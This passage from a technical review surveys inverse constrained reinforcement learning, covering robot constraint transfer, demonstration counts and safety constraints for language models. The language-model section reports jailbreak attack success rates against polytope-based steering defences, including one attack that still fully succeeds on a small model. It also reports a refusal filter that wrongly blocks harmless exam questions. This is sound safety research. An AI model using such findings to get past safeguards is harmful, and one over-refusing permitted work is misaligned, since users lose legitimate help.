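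This argument holds only if the tube is accurate and takes speed into account. If the demonstrator always drove at 10 metres per second until it had to brake or turn, a learner that used only position might forbid the last 10 metres at any speed. The car with the worst brakes would then have to start braking 30 metres away, which is over-conservative. The argument also fails if neither vehicle is more agile in every respect. A car that swerves well but brakes badly may be able to use places that a car with good brakes and poor steering has to avoid, and vice versa.

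Planning ahead also can't help a car that starts too close to the wall to stop. At 10 metres per second and 15 metres from the wall, the car with the worst brakes satisfies the transferred constraint but will crash whatever it does. Qadri and colleagues note that in some cases no policy can satisfy a transferred constraint.

### Why explicit constraints still transfer better than corrections

Yue and colleagues prove that explicit hard constraints transfer more safely than reward corrections, but their guarantee covers only actions that violate the constraint in both environments, so these problems do not contradict it. For the car with the worst brakes at full speed, this overlap is the last 10 metres. The guarantee keeps the car out of them, but the car must still work out from its own brakes that it has to slow down at 20 metres. For the car with the best brakes, the guarantee does not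 prevent unnecessary caution.

Yue and colleagues' separate bound on lost reward assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments. That assumption holds for the wall but not for the tube, so the difference between the wall and the tube can count as an error in the learned cost. Their grid-world tests are also relatively easy in this respect, because an agent without momentum can change direction at every step.

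### Separating the danger from the demonstrator's dynamics

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one constraint for each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. This intersection would approximate the failure set and could be used to calculate a tube for each new vehicle. They have not tested the idea.

Intersecting the tubes helps only a little in the braking example. The three tubes begin 5, 10 and 20 metres from the wall, so their intersection begins at 5 metres. The engineer could have got this result from the best-braking car alone, and would need a car that brakes at 50 metres per second squared to bring the intersection within 1 metre of the wall. The method is more useful when the vehicles have different strengths. If one brakes well and another steers well, the intersection can be smaller than either tube.

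Intersections also accumulate dangerous errors, because they allow any state that even one learner wrongly marks as safe. If three learners each miss 5% of the failure set, and their mistakes are independent, the intersection misses about 14%. But it removes false alarms that only one or two of the learners make.

Recordings of slow driving can reveal more about the wall than recordings of additional vehicles. At 1 metre per second, the demonstrator's car can safely come within 10 centimetres of the wall. If the recordings include slow approaches, a constraint that depends only on position must allow almost all the space in front of the wall.

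Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics and on which the new system can match the demonstrator. For the cars, one such feature is contact with the wall. Another option is the stopping margin $d-v^2/(2a)$, calculated with each car's own brakes. This feature accounts for the dynamics, so the rule "keep the margin at or above zero" gives the correct limit for all three cars. But the engineer has to know that braking matters and measure $a$ for every new car.

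Some recent robotics systems also separate constraints from the robot that follows them. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) takes constraints from a description of the task, such as keeping a cup upright, instead of inferring them from demonstrations. A planner then works out how a particular arm can satisfy them. When the researchers moved the system to another arm by changing only the planner's robot model, it succeeded in 75% of trials without constraints and 68% with them. It did worst on opening a coffee machine, succeeding in four of ten trials. The constraints still applied, but the new arm's thicker links made it hard to reach through the slim handle.

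Researchers disagree about how much of the safety calculation different robots should share. *CrossSafe* (2026) uses one Hamilton–Jacobi value function for five two-armed robots, with each robot's shape and movement as inputs. For the cars, this would mean learning a single $V$ that takes $a$ as an input. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) shares the prediction model but argues that stopping distance, footprint, joint limits and the steepest usable slope must stay specific to each robot. This second approach is easier to check when engineers know these limits exactly. A shared value function could reduce training, but a robot unlike the original five would be a harder test of it.

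### Rules about the order of events

The constraints so far apply to one state or action at a time. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns rules about whole runs, such as "avoid the blue area until you have reached the green one". It writes these rules in temporal logic, which combines simple tests, such as whether a distance is below a threshold, with words like "always", "eventually" and "until".

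The method is another version of Kim and colleagues' game. The constraint player uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate formulas and repeatedly combines and changes the best ones. A formula scores highly if many of the learner's runs break it, but scores zero if any demonstration does. Longer formulas lose points. The policy player has to keep track of which parts of the formula it has satisfied.

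Cho and colleagues tested four rules in simulation, two for navigating among coloured regions, one for wiping a surface, and one for inserting a peg into a shallow hole. The new navigation environments were 1.5 times larger and had different numbers, sizes and positions of regions. The wiping tests used new wavy surfaces. The holes were tilted by at most 10 degrees in training, but by 45 and 90 degrees in both directions in the tests. These are mostly changes of layout, although tilting the hole also changes how gravity acts on the peg.

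For one navigation rule, the learned formula was very close to the true one. The true rule required the agent to stay more than 0.2 from red regions at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue regions until it came within 0.08 of a green one. The learned thresholds were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Like the rule for Jang and colleagues' wall-following robot, the formula uses relative distances, so it still applies when the regions move.

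In the new environments, the new method had the lowest violation rates of any tested. The older methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one that did better on wiping but often got stuck at the start. The comparison favours the new method because several of the older ones can only evaluate single states and cannot express "until". All the methods had the same features related to the true constraints.

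Even so, the new method broke the peg rule in 63.3% of runs. A run counts as a failure if it breaks the rule at even one time step, and the training algorithm sometimes produces policies that violate the constraint for more reward. To distinguish bad learned rules from policies that broke good ones, Cho and colleagues took one learned rule for each task and looked only at runs that obeyed it. Of these runs, 1.3% and 18.5% broke the two true navigation rules, none broke the true wiping rule, and 11.2% broke the true peg rule. This suggests that most violations in the peg task came from the policy.

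Cho and colleagues also used the peg rule on a real robot arm, which inserted the peg into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees while keeping it in stable contact. They describe these trials as qualitative and give no violation rate. The arm reused the rule but needed a new policy for each experiment, which took four hours of optimisation with up to 10,000 steps on the real robot. Training on the real system is acceptable when a mistake means a dropped peg, but it would not be a safe way for a car to learn to avoid a wall.

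## How many demonstrations are needed

The experiments described so far used between one and several hundred demonstrations. The number a learner needs depends mainly on how tempting the forbidden option is. Two demonstrators who avoid a shortcut are good evidence of a rule if almost anyone would take it when allowed, but even hundreds are weak evidence if hardly anyone would take it anyway.

### Counting by temptation

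Suppose that an agent without the constraint would take some option with probability $p$. In Scobee and Sastry's likelihood model, a ban on that option makes $n$ demonstrations that avoid it $(1-p)^{-n}$ times as likely. For the demonstrations to be at least 20 times as likely with the ban as without it, the learner needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} .$$

In the charger example, a free agent takes route A through the wet cell w with probability 0.867. The formula gives 1.5, so two demonstrations are enough to support a ban on w. Once w is forbidden, the agent takes route C through cell v with probability 0.119, and the learner needs 24 demonstrations to support a ban on v. For an option that a free agent would take once in 1,000 runs, the learner needs about 3,000. When $p$ is small, the number of demonstrations needed is roughly $3/p$, so it doubles when $p$ is halved.

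A ratio of 20 to 1 gives 95% confidence only if the cell had a 50% chance of being forbidden beforehand. If only one cell in 100 is forbidden, the same evidence raises the probability from 1% to 17%. Reaching 95% from there takes four demonstrations for w and 60 for v.

The formula assumes that the learner knows the task reward and the noise parameter $\beta$, which sets how consistently the demonstrator picks the best route. The next table shows how much $\beta$ matters with one forbidden route, one permitted route and a score of −1 per step.

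| Forbidden route, compared with the demonstrator's | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps shorter | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Same length | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 steps longer | 10 | 24 | 166 |
| 4 steps longer | 24 | 166 | 8,932 |

As the demonstrator becomes more consistent, the learner needs fewer demonstrations to infer that a tempting option is banned and more to infer that an untempting one is. If the demonstrator is perfectly consistent, one demonstration is enough to infer that any shorter route is banned, but no number is enough for a longer route. Chou and colleagues' 2018 method uses this logic. A learner that assumes $\beta=0.5$ when the true value is 2 will accept a ban on the slightly longer route after ten demonstrations, although it should wait for 166.

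The demonstrations also have to be independent. Someone who walks to the charger the same way every morning out of habit may have chosen that route only once, so 24 recordings of that person could provide little more evidence than one.

### Samples from exploration

In formal results, sample size can be measured in units other than demonstrations. Yue and colleagues (2024) analyze a learner that has to explore an environment with unknown dynamics. Each sample is one step, in which the learner takes an action, sees which state follows, and observes what the demonstrator would do in the state it has visited. The learner therefore needs the demonstrator to be available in every state it visits, whereas recordings cover only the states the demonstrator chose to visit.

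The learned set of costs must be accurate in two ways. Every cost that truly fits must have a close match in the set, so that the learner doesn't miss explanations. Every cost in the set must also be close to one that truly fits, so that the learner doesn't keep too many explanations.

Yue and colleagues propose two exploration algorithms. The first, BEAR, sends the agent where its cost estimate is most uncertain. BEAR has the same sample bound given earlier for explicit constraints. This bound grows with the number of state-action pairs and rises steeply as the permitted error or the smallest nonzero difference in reward shrinks.

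The guarantee is far too loose for planning data collection. Without its logarithmic factors, the bound is about 12 trillion samples for a floor with 25 cells and four possible moves, assuming a discount factor of 0.9, rewards and costs of at most 1, a smallest difference of 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.1 in the expected total cost. This is an upper limit, and Yue and colleagues leave lower limits to future work, so the analysis does not show how many samples the problem requires.

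The second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still be optimal, meaning those that earn a high reward and roughly respect the current estimate of the constraint. In four grid worlds with 5% random moves, it was the most sample-efficient of six exploration strategies. In two of these worlds, however, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one, because some forbidden cells did not affect the demonstrator's best behaviour. For the same reason, the learner would not mark v as forbidden no matter how many samples it collected.

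PCSE's restriction also gives little protection early on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and costs of at most 1, no policy can have an expected total cost above 10. The algorithm initially accepts policies whose estimated cost is up to 40 above the lowest possible, so it excludes no policy on safety grounds. This is fine in a simulator, but a real robot could enter the puddle many times before the restriction had any effect.

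### Checking whether the recordings are enough

An engineer who already has some demonstrations may only need to know whether to collect more. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for deciding this. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 80%, and the method tries to find a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. With few demonstrations the constraint has to be very strict, but more demonstrations allow a looser one at the same confidence level.

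The confidence-aware method uses a neural network to compare a new run with each demonstration. The network's outputs act as fractional counts of evidence that the run is allowed or forbidden, and the totals determine a Beta distribution over the run's feasibility score. Liu and colleagues' variational method also learns Beta distributions, but the confidence-aware method uses a low percentile of the distribution, such as the 20th for a confidence level of 80%.

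For example, suppose five demonstrations count fully in favour of a run and none against it. The distribution is then Beta(6, 1), and its 20th percentile is 0.76. With 50 demonstrations in favour, the distribution is Beta(51, 1), and the percentile rises to 0.97. A run with no evidence either way scores only 0.2, so a policy has to stay close to what demonstrators have done until there is more evidence.

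The user checks whether there are enough demonstrations by training a policy under the learned constraint and measuring how much reward it earns. If the reward is below the required level, the user collects more demonstrations and repeats the process.

The researchers tested this on the simulated robots and motorway tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. For the Walker robot at a confidence level of 80%, the violation rate eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. The method had fewer violations and more reward than the variational method each time. On the pendulum, which has been difficult for every method, violations stayed high even with 300 demonstrations. In another test with 150 Walker demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

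The researchers treat a violation rate below 20% as consistent with 80% confidence, but these are different quantities. A policy that obeys the learned constraint never commits a violation if that constraint is at least as strict as the true one, but otherwise it could commit one in every run. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a policy without violations.

A bigger problem for transfer is that the test of sufficiency relies on the reward for the original task. The charger robot would earn the full reward whether v was forbidden or allowed, so it could pass the test with no useful evidence about v. The method is better suited to deciding whether a robot is ready for the demonstrated task than whether its constraint can be used in another task.

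### Starting from related tasks

Meta-learning uses earlier tasks to find a good starting point for a new one, so the learner needs less data from the new task. Liu and Zhu applied it to constraint inference in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Kim and colleagues' multi-task method assumes all tasks share one constraint, but meta-learning can also suit tasks with different but related constraints.

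In the Bayesian version of the charger example, experience from earlier buildings could reduce the number of demonstrations the robot needs. Suppose that nine out of ten cells resembling v were forbidden in those buildings. If the robot starts with a 90% probability that v is forbidden, six runs along route B are enough to raise it to 95%, compared with 24 if it starts from 50%.

These savings depend on the new building being like the old ones. If v is actually safe, a single demonstrator who crosses it would correct the mistake, but nobody has a reason to cross it on the way to the charger, so the robot would keep an unnecessary ban from the old buildings. A misleading starting estimate can also be dangerous. If the old buildings had no stairwells, the robot may start with a low probability that one is forbidden and need many more demonstrations to correct this.

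### Choosing which demonstrations to request

As the parcel errand showed, one well-chosen task can reveal more about v than many trips to the charger. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* automates the choice of such errands for robots that move continuously. Its algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions to find the moments when the demonstrated path touches the unknown constraint's boundary, and which way the boundary faces there.
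2. Fit a Gaussian process to these points. This is a statistical model that estimates the constraint everywhere, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Then draw several plausible constraints from it.
3. For each plausible constraint, find the point on its boundary where the model is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal such that the shortest path between them should press against the boundary near that point, and request a demonstration.

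The best start and goal positions for a demonstration depend on the shape of the boundary. If the boundary bulges outwards, they should be on either side of the bulge, but if it curves inwards, a different placement is more likely to produce contact. The shape isn't known in advance, so the algorithm requests one demonstration with each placement.

The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table gives the share of test points each learner correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

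| System | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Ground vehicle, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Ground vehicle, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |
| Point moving in three dimensions | 99.14% | 97.24% |

Random demonstrations were already enough to classify most of the space correctly. The improvement was mostly near the edges of the obstacles, where a robot looking for a short path is likely to go. For the quadcopter, the error fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. The method also appeared more accurate on a robot arm with seven joints, in simulation and on hardware, but the researchers gave no accuracy figures because the arm's seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

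The researchers plotted accuracy against the number of rounds, and each round adds two demonstrations for every plausible constraint drawn. The results are therefore good evidence that choosing starts and goals helps, but they do not establish how many demonstrations a person would have to give. The method also requires known dynamics, a known task cost and demonstrators who are at least locally optimal.

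Asking for a demonstration is safer than letting the robot experiment, because the demonstrator knows where the hazard is. But in the experiments, the algorithm aimed for starting points with an estimated 55% chance of being safe, or 30% in some cases, so it could request a demonstration that began inside an obstacle. A person would refuse such a request, but an automated demonstrator would need a separate check.

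### Making unsafe examples from safe recordings

When better-chosen demonstrations aren't available, the learner can try to learn more from the ones it has. Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT, does this by generating better-scoring variants of the demonstrated runs. It makes 64 copies of a 24-step section of a demonstration, each with randomly altered actions. It keeps a copy if the predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward after the section ends, exceeds the prediction for the demonstrator's own actions.

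Zhang and colleagues prove that every copy kept in this way breaks the constraint at some point if the demonstration is the best possible and the predictions are exact. Chou and colleagues' 2018 method uses the same idea, but with known dynamics instead of a learned model. Because the predictions are not exact in practice, Zhang and colleagues checked the kept copies against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks, and at least 92% contained a real violation. In the HalfCheetah task, where the robot had to stay in front of a wall, none of the kept copies were past the wall at the first step, but 83% were at the last step, so short predictions would have missed the violations.

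A second part of the training uses the demonstrations themselves, through a simplified form of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The next table shows why both parts are needed by comparing what share of the recorded steps in a separate dataset each version allowed.

| Task and constraint | Truly safe | Altered copies only | Optimality conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
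| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

The altered copies help the learner rank states by danger but do not establish how dangerous a state must be to count as unsafe, and on their own they lead the learner to forbid everything. The optimality conditions alone usually allow too much. Combining the two gives constraints much closer to the true ones, although they allowed fewer steps than they should have on all five tasks. This suggests that the learned constraints are somewhat too strict, which could matter if an engineer reused them for another task.

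The learner had about 50,000 steps from 50 demonstrations for each of these tasks. The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an earlier method for learning constraints from recordings. ICSDICE also received 200,000 steps from less capable policies that might have broken the constraint. The new method reduced the average number of violations on every task, by 35% to 97%. In the task that limited Ant's forward speed, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, while the reward fell by about 10%. On HalfCheetah, violations fell only from 83 to 54.

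The method learned these constraints without unsafe data, but training the final policies did involve such data. To match the procedure used for ICSDICE, Zhang and colleagues trained every policy partly on the 200,000 additional steps, after removing those that the learned constraint classified as unsafe. The method also relies on a known reward. When they replaced the known reward with a learned one, violations in the Ant joint-speed task rose from 15 to at least 67.

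Zhang and colleagues also tested the method in four simple mazes with about 30,000 demonstrated steps each. They measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. The overlap averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. They labelled the 15% of locations with the highest scores as unsafe for every method, so the comparison shows that the new method is better at ranking locations, but not that it would find the right size for the unsafe region by itself.

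### Learning from one demonstration

Zhang and colleagues also report results from a single demonstration, but for a much easier problem in which the learner knows the form of the constraint and has to find one number. For a swimming robot and a quadcopter, the number was the squared radius of a round obstacle whose centre was known. For HalfCheetah and Ant, it was the position of a boundary. This version solves the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions directly and does not generate altered copies.

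| System | True value | Learned from one demonstration | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.048 | Not tested |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 | Not tested |
| HalfCheetah | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

The Ant result would forbid almost one unit of safe ground, while the ICSDICE result would let the robot go almost one unit past the boundary. Zhang and colleagues link their own error on Ant to demonstrations further from optimal.

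Other results from very few demonstrations also depend on what the learner knew beforehand, as the next table shows.

| Study | Demonstrations | What the learner already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues, 2018, hilly ground | 1 path | Only steepness mattered |
| Nguyen and colleagues, robot teams | 1 step | The obstacle's shape and radius, and the planned action |
| Zhang and colleagues, one unknown number | 1 run | The form of the constraint |
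| Chou and colleagues, 2020, serving drinks | 5 runs | The form of the constraint, with 15 unknown numbers |
| Zhang and colleagues, neural constraints | 50 runs | The reward, but not the form of the constraint |

A narrow class of constraints reduces the number of demonstrations needed because evidence about one state also counts for others. Suppose that a building has 100 stairwells and that a free agent would enter each of them in one run out of 1,000, never more than one per run. A learner that treats the stairwells as separate cells needs about 3,000 demonstrations to infer a ban on any one of them. A learner that considers only the rule "never enter a stairwell" needs 29, because a free agent would break this rule in one run out of ten. The smaller number is enough only if the stairwells belong together. If one of them is a harmless ramp, the learner will forbid it too, with very little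 evidence about the ramp itself.

### What a handful can show

Five demonstrations can provide 20-to-1 evidence for a ban only if an unconstrained agent would have taken the forbidden option in at least 45% of runs. The threshold falls to 26% with ten demonstrations and to about 6% with 50. If an unconstrained agent would meet a hazard once in 1,000 runs, five demonstrations raise the probability of a ban from 50% to only 50.1%.

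A few demonstrations can still help show what is safe. If the constraint is hard and the demonstrators are careful, every state they visited is permitted, and a robot can stay within those states without knowing why the others might be dangerous. This is often enough for a task that doesn't change. If a new task leads past a stairwell that the demonstrators had no reason to enter, it is better to tell the robot about the stairwell or to request a demonstration in which the stairs would be the quickest route.

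## Learning constraints for language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated robots, whose constraints limit a position, a speed or an angle. A language model has no position to measure, and rules such as "do not reveal private data" are hard to turn into numbers. Researchers have described text generation in the same mathematical framework, but the main studies learn constraints from labelled examples of unsafe text rather than from demonstrations of careful writing.

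### Writing as a series of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the constrained decision process, the state is all the text so far, including the user's request, and the action is the next token. The model is the policy, because it gives a probability for every possible next token. If $s_t$ is the current text and $a_t$ the chosen token, the dynamics are simply

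$$s_{t+1}=s_t\,\Vert\,a_t,$$

where $\Vert$ means joining the two together. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe these dynamics as known and deterministic, so there is no equivalent of a slippery floor. This holds only while the model writes alone. When a user replies or a tool returns a result, the next state also depends on something outside the model.

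The task reward is harder to specify for a language model than for the charger robot, which loses 1 point per step, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. As Sun and van der Schaar explain, developers have to learn the reward from data, such as people's choices between pairs of answers. Text generation therefore reverses the usual situation in robotics, where engineers often know the reward but not the dynamics.

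An option that a demonstrator never uses suggests a rule only if it would have earned a higher reward than what the demonstrator did. Suppose that a customer-service worker never gives out another customer's address and never mentions lighthouses. Callers sometimes ask for an address, so the worker's refusal to give one suggests a rule, but nobody asks about lighthouses. Without a reward that shows which answers would have helped the caller, a learner can't distinguish between the two omissions.

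The learner also can't list the possible states, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens. It therefore needs features that many texts share. A discount factor below 1 favors short answers, but it also gives less weight to harm that comes late in an answer. At 0.99, an unsafe sentence 300 tokens in counts about 5% as much as one at the start.

### Good and bad runs through a text grid

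Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning the reward and the constraints together from demonstrations of both desirable and undesirable behaviour. One of their undesirable examples is an answer that gives Berlin as the capital of France and then insults the user. Even with a label, this example is ambiguous because the fault could be the wrong city, the insult or both.

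Let $R$ be the learned reward and $C_k$ one of $K$ learned costs, with limit $H_k$. The learner maximises

$$\sum_{\tau^+}\log P_R(\tau^+)-\sum_{\tau^-}\log P_{R,C}(\tau^-)-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J^{\pi}(C_k)-H_k\big)^2 ,$$

where $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$ are positive and negative runs, $J^{\pi}(C_k)$ is the policy's expected discounted cost, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The probability $P_R$ of a run grows exponentially with its discounted reward, and $P_{R,C}$ does the same after subtracting the weighted costs. The objective thus makes positive runs likely and negative runs unlikely, while keeping the policy's cost close to the limit.

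Because the last term is squared, it penalises a policy for being safer than the limit as well as for exceeding it. The objective also does not cleanly separate the constraint from the reward. To make insults less likely, the learner can raise their cost or lower their reward, and both changes affect the second term the same way. If no positive run contains an insult, lowering the reward also improves the first term, because it leaves more probability for the positive runs. Training may therefore encode the safety rule in the reward, where it is harder to reuse.

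The experiment avoids this problem by fixing the reward. An agent moves through a 5-by-5 grid in which each state is a sentence such as "You are in room (1, 2)" and each action is a command such as "go north". The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. An attempt counts as successful if the agent gets there within 50 steps. Room (2, 2) is dangerous from the start. After 100 training epochs, room (3, 3) becomes dangerous too, as if a fire had spread.

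The learned constraint here is a table of estimated violation probabilities, one for each of the 100 combinations of room and action. Chua and colleagues label every step of a safe run 0 and every step of an unsafe run 1, including harmless steps before the danger. If half the recorded runs that begin by going north later enter a dangerous room, the estimated violation probability for that first step will be 50%. This may explain why some harmless actions had slightly raised probabilities in the finished table. Chua and colleagues then train the policy on the reward minus half the estimated probability, so the test uses the constraint as a reward correction.

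The next table gives averages over ten trials. An agent can commit several violations in one episode, and an episode is a success only if the agent reaches the goal without a violation.

| Agent and constraint | Violations per episode, before the change | Violations per episode, after | Success rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, learned | 0.83 | 1.52 | 23% |
| Tabular, none | 1.76 | 2.59 | 19% |
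| Tabular, hand-coded | 1.10 | 1.86 | 21% |
| DistilBERT, learned | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| DistilBERT, none | 1.34 | 2.18 | 29% |
| DistilBERT, hand-coded | 0.08 | 0.04 | 90% |

The tabular agent with the learned constraint committed fewer violations than the one without a constraint. It also committed fewer than the agent with the hand-coded constraint, but only by about one standard error, so that difference could easily be chance. All three tabular agents, even the one with the correct constraint, succeeded in fewer than a quarter of episodes. Chua and colleagues suggest that their simplified training algorithm had trouble finding safe routes.

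DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, never entered a dangerous room with the learned constraint, but it succeeded in only 20% of episodes, compared with 90% with the hand-coded constraint. Two trials with complete success and eight with none would produce the reported standard deviation of 0.4. An agent that stays near the start also commits no violations, so the lack of violations is weak evidence that DistilBERT learned where the danger was.

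The experiment also did not test whether a learned constraint can be reused. After the second room became dangerous, both the constraint and the policy kept training on new demonstrations that accounted for the change. A fixed table would have contained no warning about room (3, 3). Even a general rule against burning rooms would not have helped, because the descriptions give only room numbers. Chua and colleagues also claim their method is more robust to adversarial prompts than reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. The grid test includes neither adversarial prompts nor that training method.

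Negative demonstrations may not have been necessary in this grid. Of the 70 shortest routes to the goal, 36 pass through room (2, 2). If a safe demonstrator chose at random among the other 34, five runs would provide about 37-to-1 evidence for a ban on that room, by the earlier likelihood formula. Five runs after the change would provide about 24-to-1 evidence for a ban on room (3, 3).

### A polytope inside the model

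Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, look for a safety boundary in a language model's internal representation, the list of numbers that the model computes at an intermediate layer while processing text. They used three small, older models with roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (Llama2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B). This list has 4,096 numbers in the two larger models and 1,536 in the smallest. An extra layer, the concept encoder, turns the list into 16,384 features, and training encourages most of them to be zero for any given text.

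The safe region is a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. If $f$ is the feature vector of a text, the text counts as safe only if $\phi_k\cdot f\le\xi_k$ for each of the $K$ faces. To find the directions $\phi_k$ and thresholds $\xi_k$, Chen and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i\ \text{safe}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa+\phi_k\cdot f_i-\xi_k\big]_+ +\sum_{i\ \text{unsafe}}\big[\kappa-\phi_{z(i)}\cdot f_i+\xi_{z(i)}\big]_+ ,$$

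plus terms that limit the size of the features and face directions. The brackets replace negative values with zero, $\kappa$ is a safety margin, and $z(i)$ is the face assigned to unsafe text $i$. With a margin of 1, a safe text that lies 3 units inside every face adds nothing to the loss. An unsafe text that lies 0.4 units inside its assigned face adds 1.4, so training moves the face or the features until the text falls outside.

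Chen and Krause also worked on CoCoRL, Lindner and colleagues' method, and the 2025 paper cites CoCoRL's argument that mixtures of safe policies are safe. CoCoRL needs only safe demonstrations because it uses their convex hull as the permitted region. The usual algorithm for calculating a hull is impractical with thousands of features, because its running time can grow as $N^{2048}$ for $N$ examples with 4,096 numbers each. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the hull with a classifier, which needs labelled unsafe text to determine where the permitted region's faces should go.

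CoCoRL's guarantee no longer holds after this change. Suppose the safe texts lie at 0 and 1 along one direction, and an unsafe text lies at 3. The hull of the safe texts ends at 1, but the classifier may place its boundary at 2. It would then accept a new text at 1.8, beyond every safe example.

CoCoRL's guarantee would fail even if Chen and colleagues had calculated the hull, because its proof is about a policy's average feature totals over many runs. Following each of two safe policies half the time, for example, gives the midpoint of their average totals. But the midpoint between the representations of two safe texts may belong to a third text with a different meaning, and the proof does not show that this text is safe. Chen and colleagues also discuss a separate theoretical limit on the number of labelled examples needed, assuming that a polytope can perfectly separate safe from unsafe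 text and that training finds it. They acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify.

They measured classification on BeaverTails, a dataset of about 330,000 labelled questions and answers covering 14 categories of harm. Across all categories, the polytope correctly classified 80% to 82% of the test texts, depending on the model. An ordinary neural network of similar size reached 83% to 84%, and a single flat face reached 80% to 81%, so the additional faces improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. When they trained a separate polytope for each category, accuracy was lowest for misinformation, at 72% to 76%, and was about 93% to 94% for privacy violations.

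The faces offer some insight into what the classifier has learned. Chen and colleagues trained the joint polytope without category labels, but some faces specialised anyway. One reacted most strongly to bullying, for example, and another to kidnapping. Many faces stayed inactive.

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, extend the method to a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text with a small number of active features, and then train a separate classifier for each category. With this setup, two faces gave the best results in 12 of the 14 categories. Accuracy was about 95% to 99% in the 13 categories reported for the instruction-tuned model. The training and tests use the same dataset, so the results do not measure transfer.

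Uehara and colleagues also tried cones instead of flat faces, with unsafe texts inside the cones and safe texts outside. This differs even more from CoCoRL, because the midpoint between two safe points can fall inside a cone and so be unsafe.

### New attacks and familiar harms

Chen and colleagues also use a polytope to change what the model writes. Before each token, their algorithm checks whether the representation lies inside the safe region. If it does not, the algorithm searches for a nearby representation that does, and the model continues from there. This method resembles the safety filters used for robots.

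They tested this steering against nine attacks that try to get a model to produce harmful answers. For each model, they trained the polytope on three of the most effective attacks, so the other six were new to it. They used the same labeling shortcut as in the text grid, counting every token in a harmful answer as unsafe. The next table gives the average success rate of the nine attacks. "Refusal" means that the system inserts "Sorry" whenever the representation leaves the polytope.

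| Model | No defence | Steering with the polytope | Steering with an ordinary network | Refusal outside the polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 11.5% |

Steering worked better with the polytope than with an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters, although the network classified the texts slightly more accurately. However, the averages don't show how much the results varied between attacks. Chen and colleagues always left one strong attack out of training. Steering reduced its success rate from 60% to 2% on Llama2-7B and from 100% to 14% on Ministral-8B. On Qwen2-1.5B it stayed at 100%, while the other eight attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on average.

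Steering barely affected the models' general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. But refusal reduced Ministral-8B's score from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to chance. Its polytope is apparently over-conservative and classifies many harmless exam questions as unsafe. Steering hides this problem if a small change in the representation seldom changes the chosen answer. Chen and colleagues also report that steered models, particularly Ministral-8B, sometimes wrote incoherent text under attack. Such text may count as a successful defence even though it is useless to the user.

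The new attack methods test whether the constraint withstands unfamiliar ways of asking for harmful content, but not whether it covers an unfamiliar harm, because Chen and colleagues trained on all 14 BeaverTails categories. A more relevant experiment for transfer would be to train the polytope on 13 categories and test it on the remaining one.

### Learning from safe text alone

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no unsafe training examples. It learns what acceptable prompts look like and flags any prompt that differs too much from them. The paper reports leading results on 18 benchmarks, and a model trained only on safe English text also worked in more than 14 languages.

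Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, apply a similar idea to the internal representations of six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. Their simpler method groups about 206,000 safe examples into clusters of similar texts. For a new text $x$, it finds the nearest cluster and calculates

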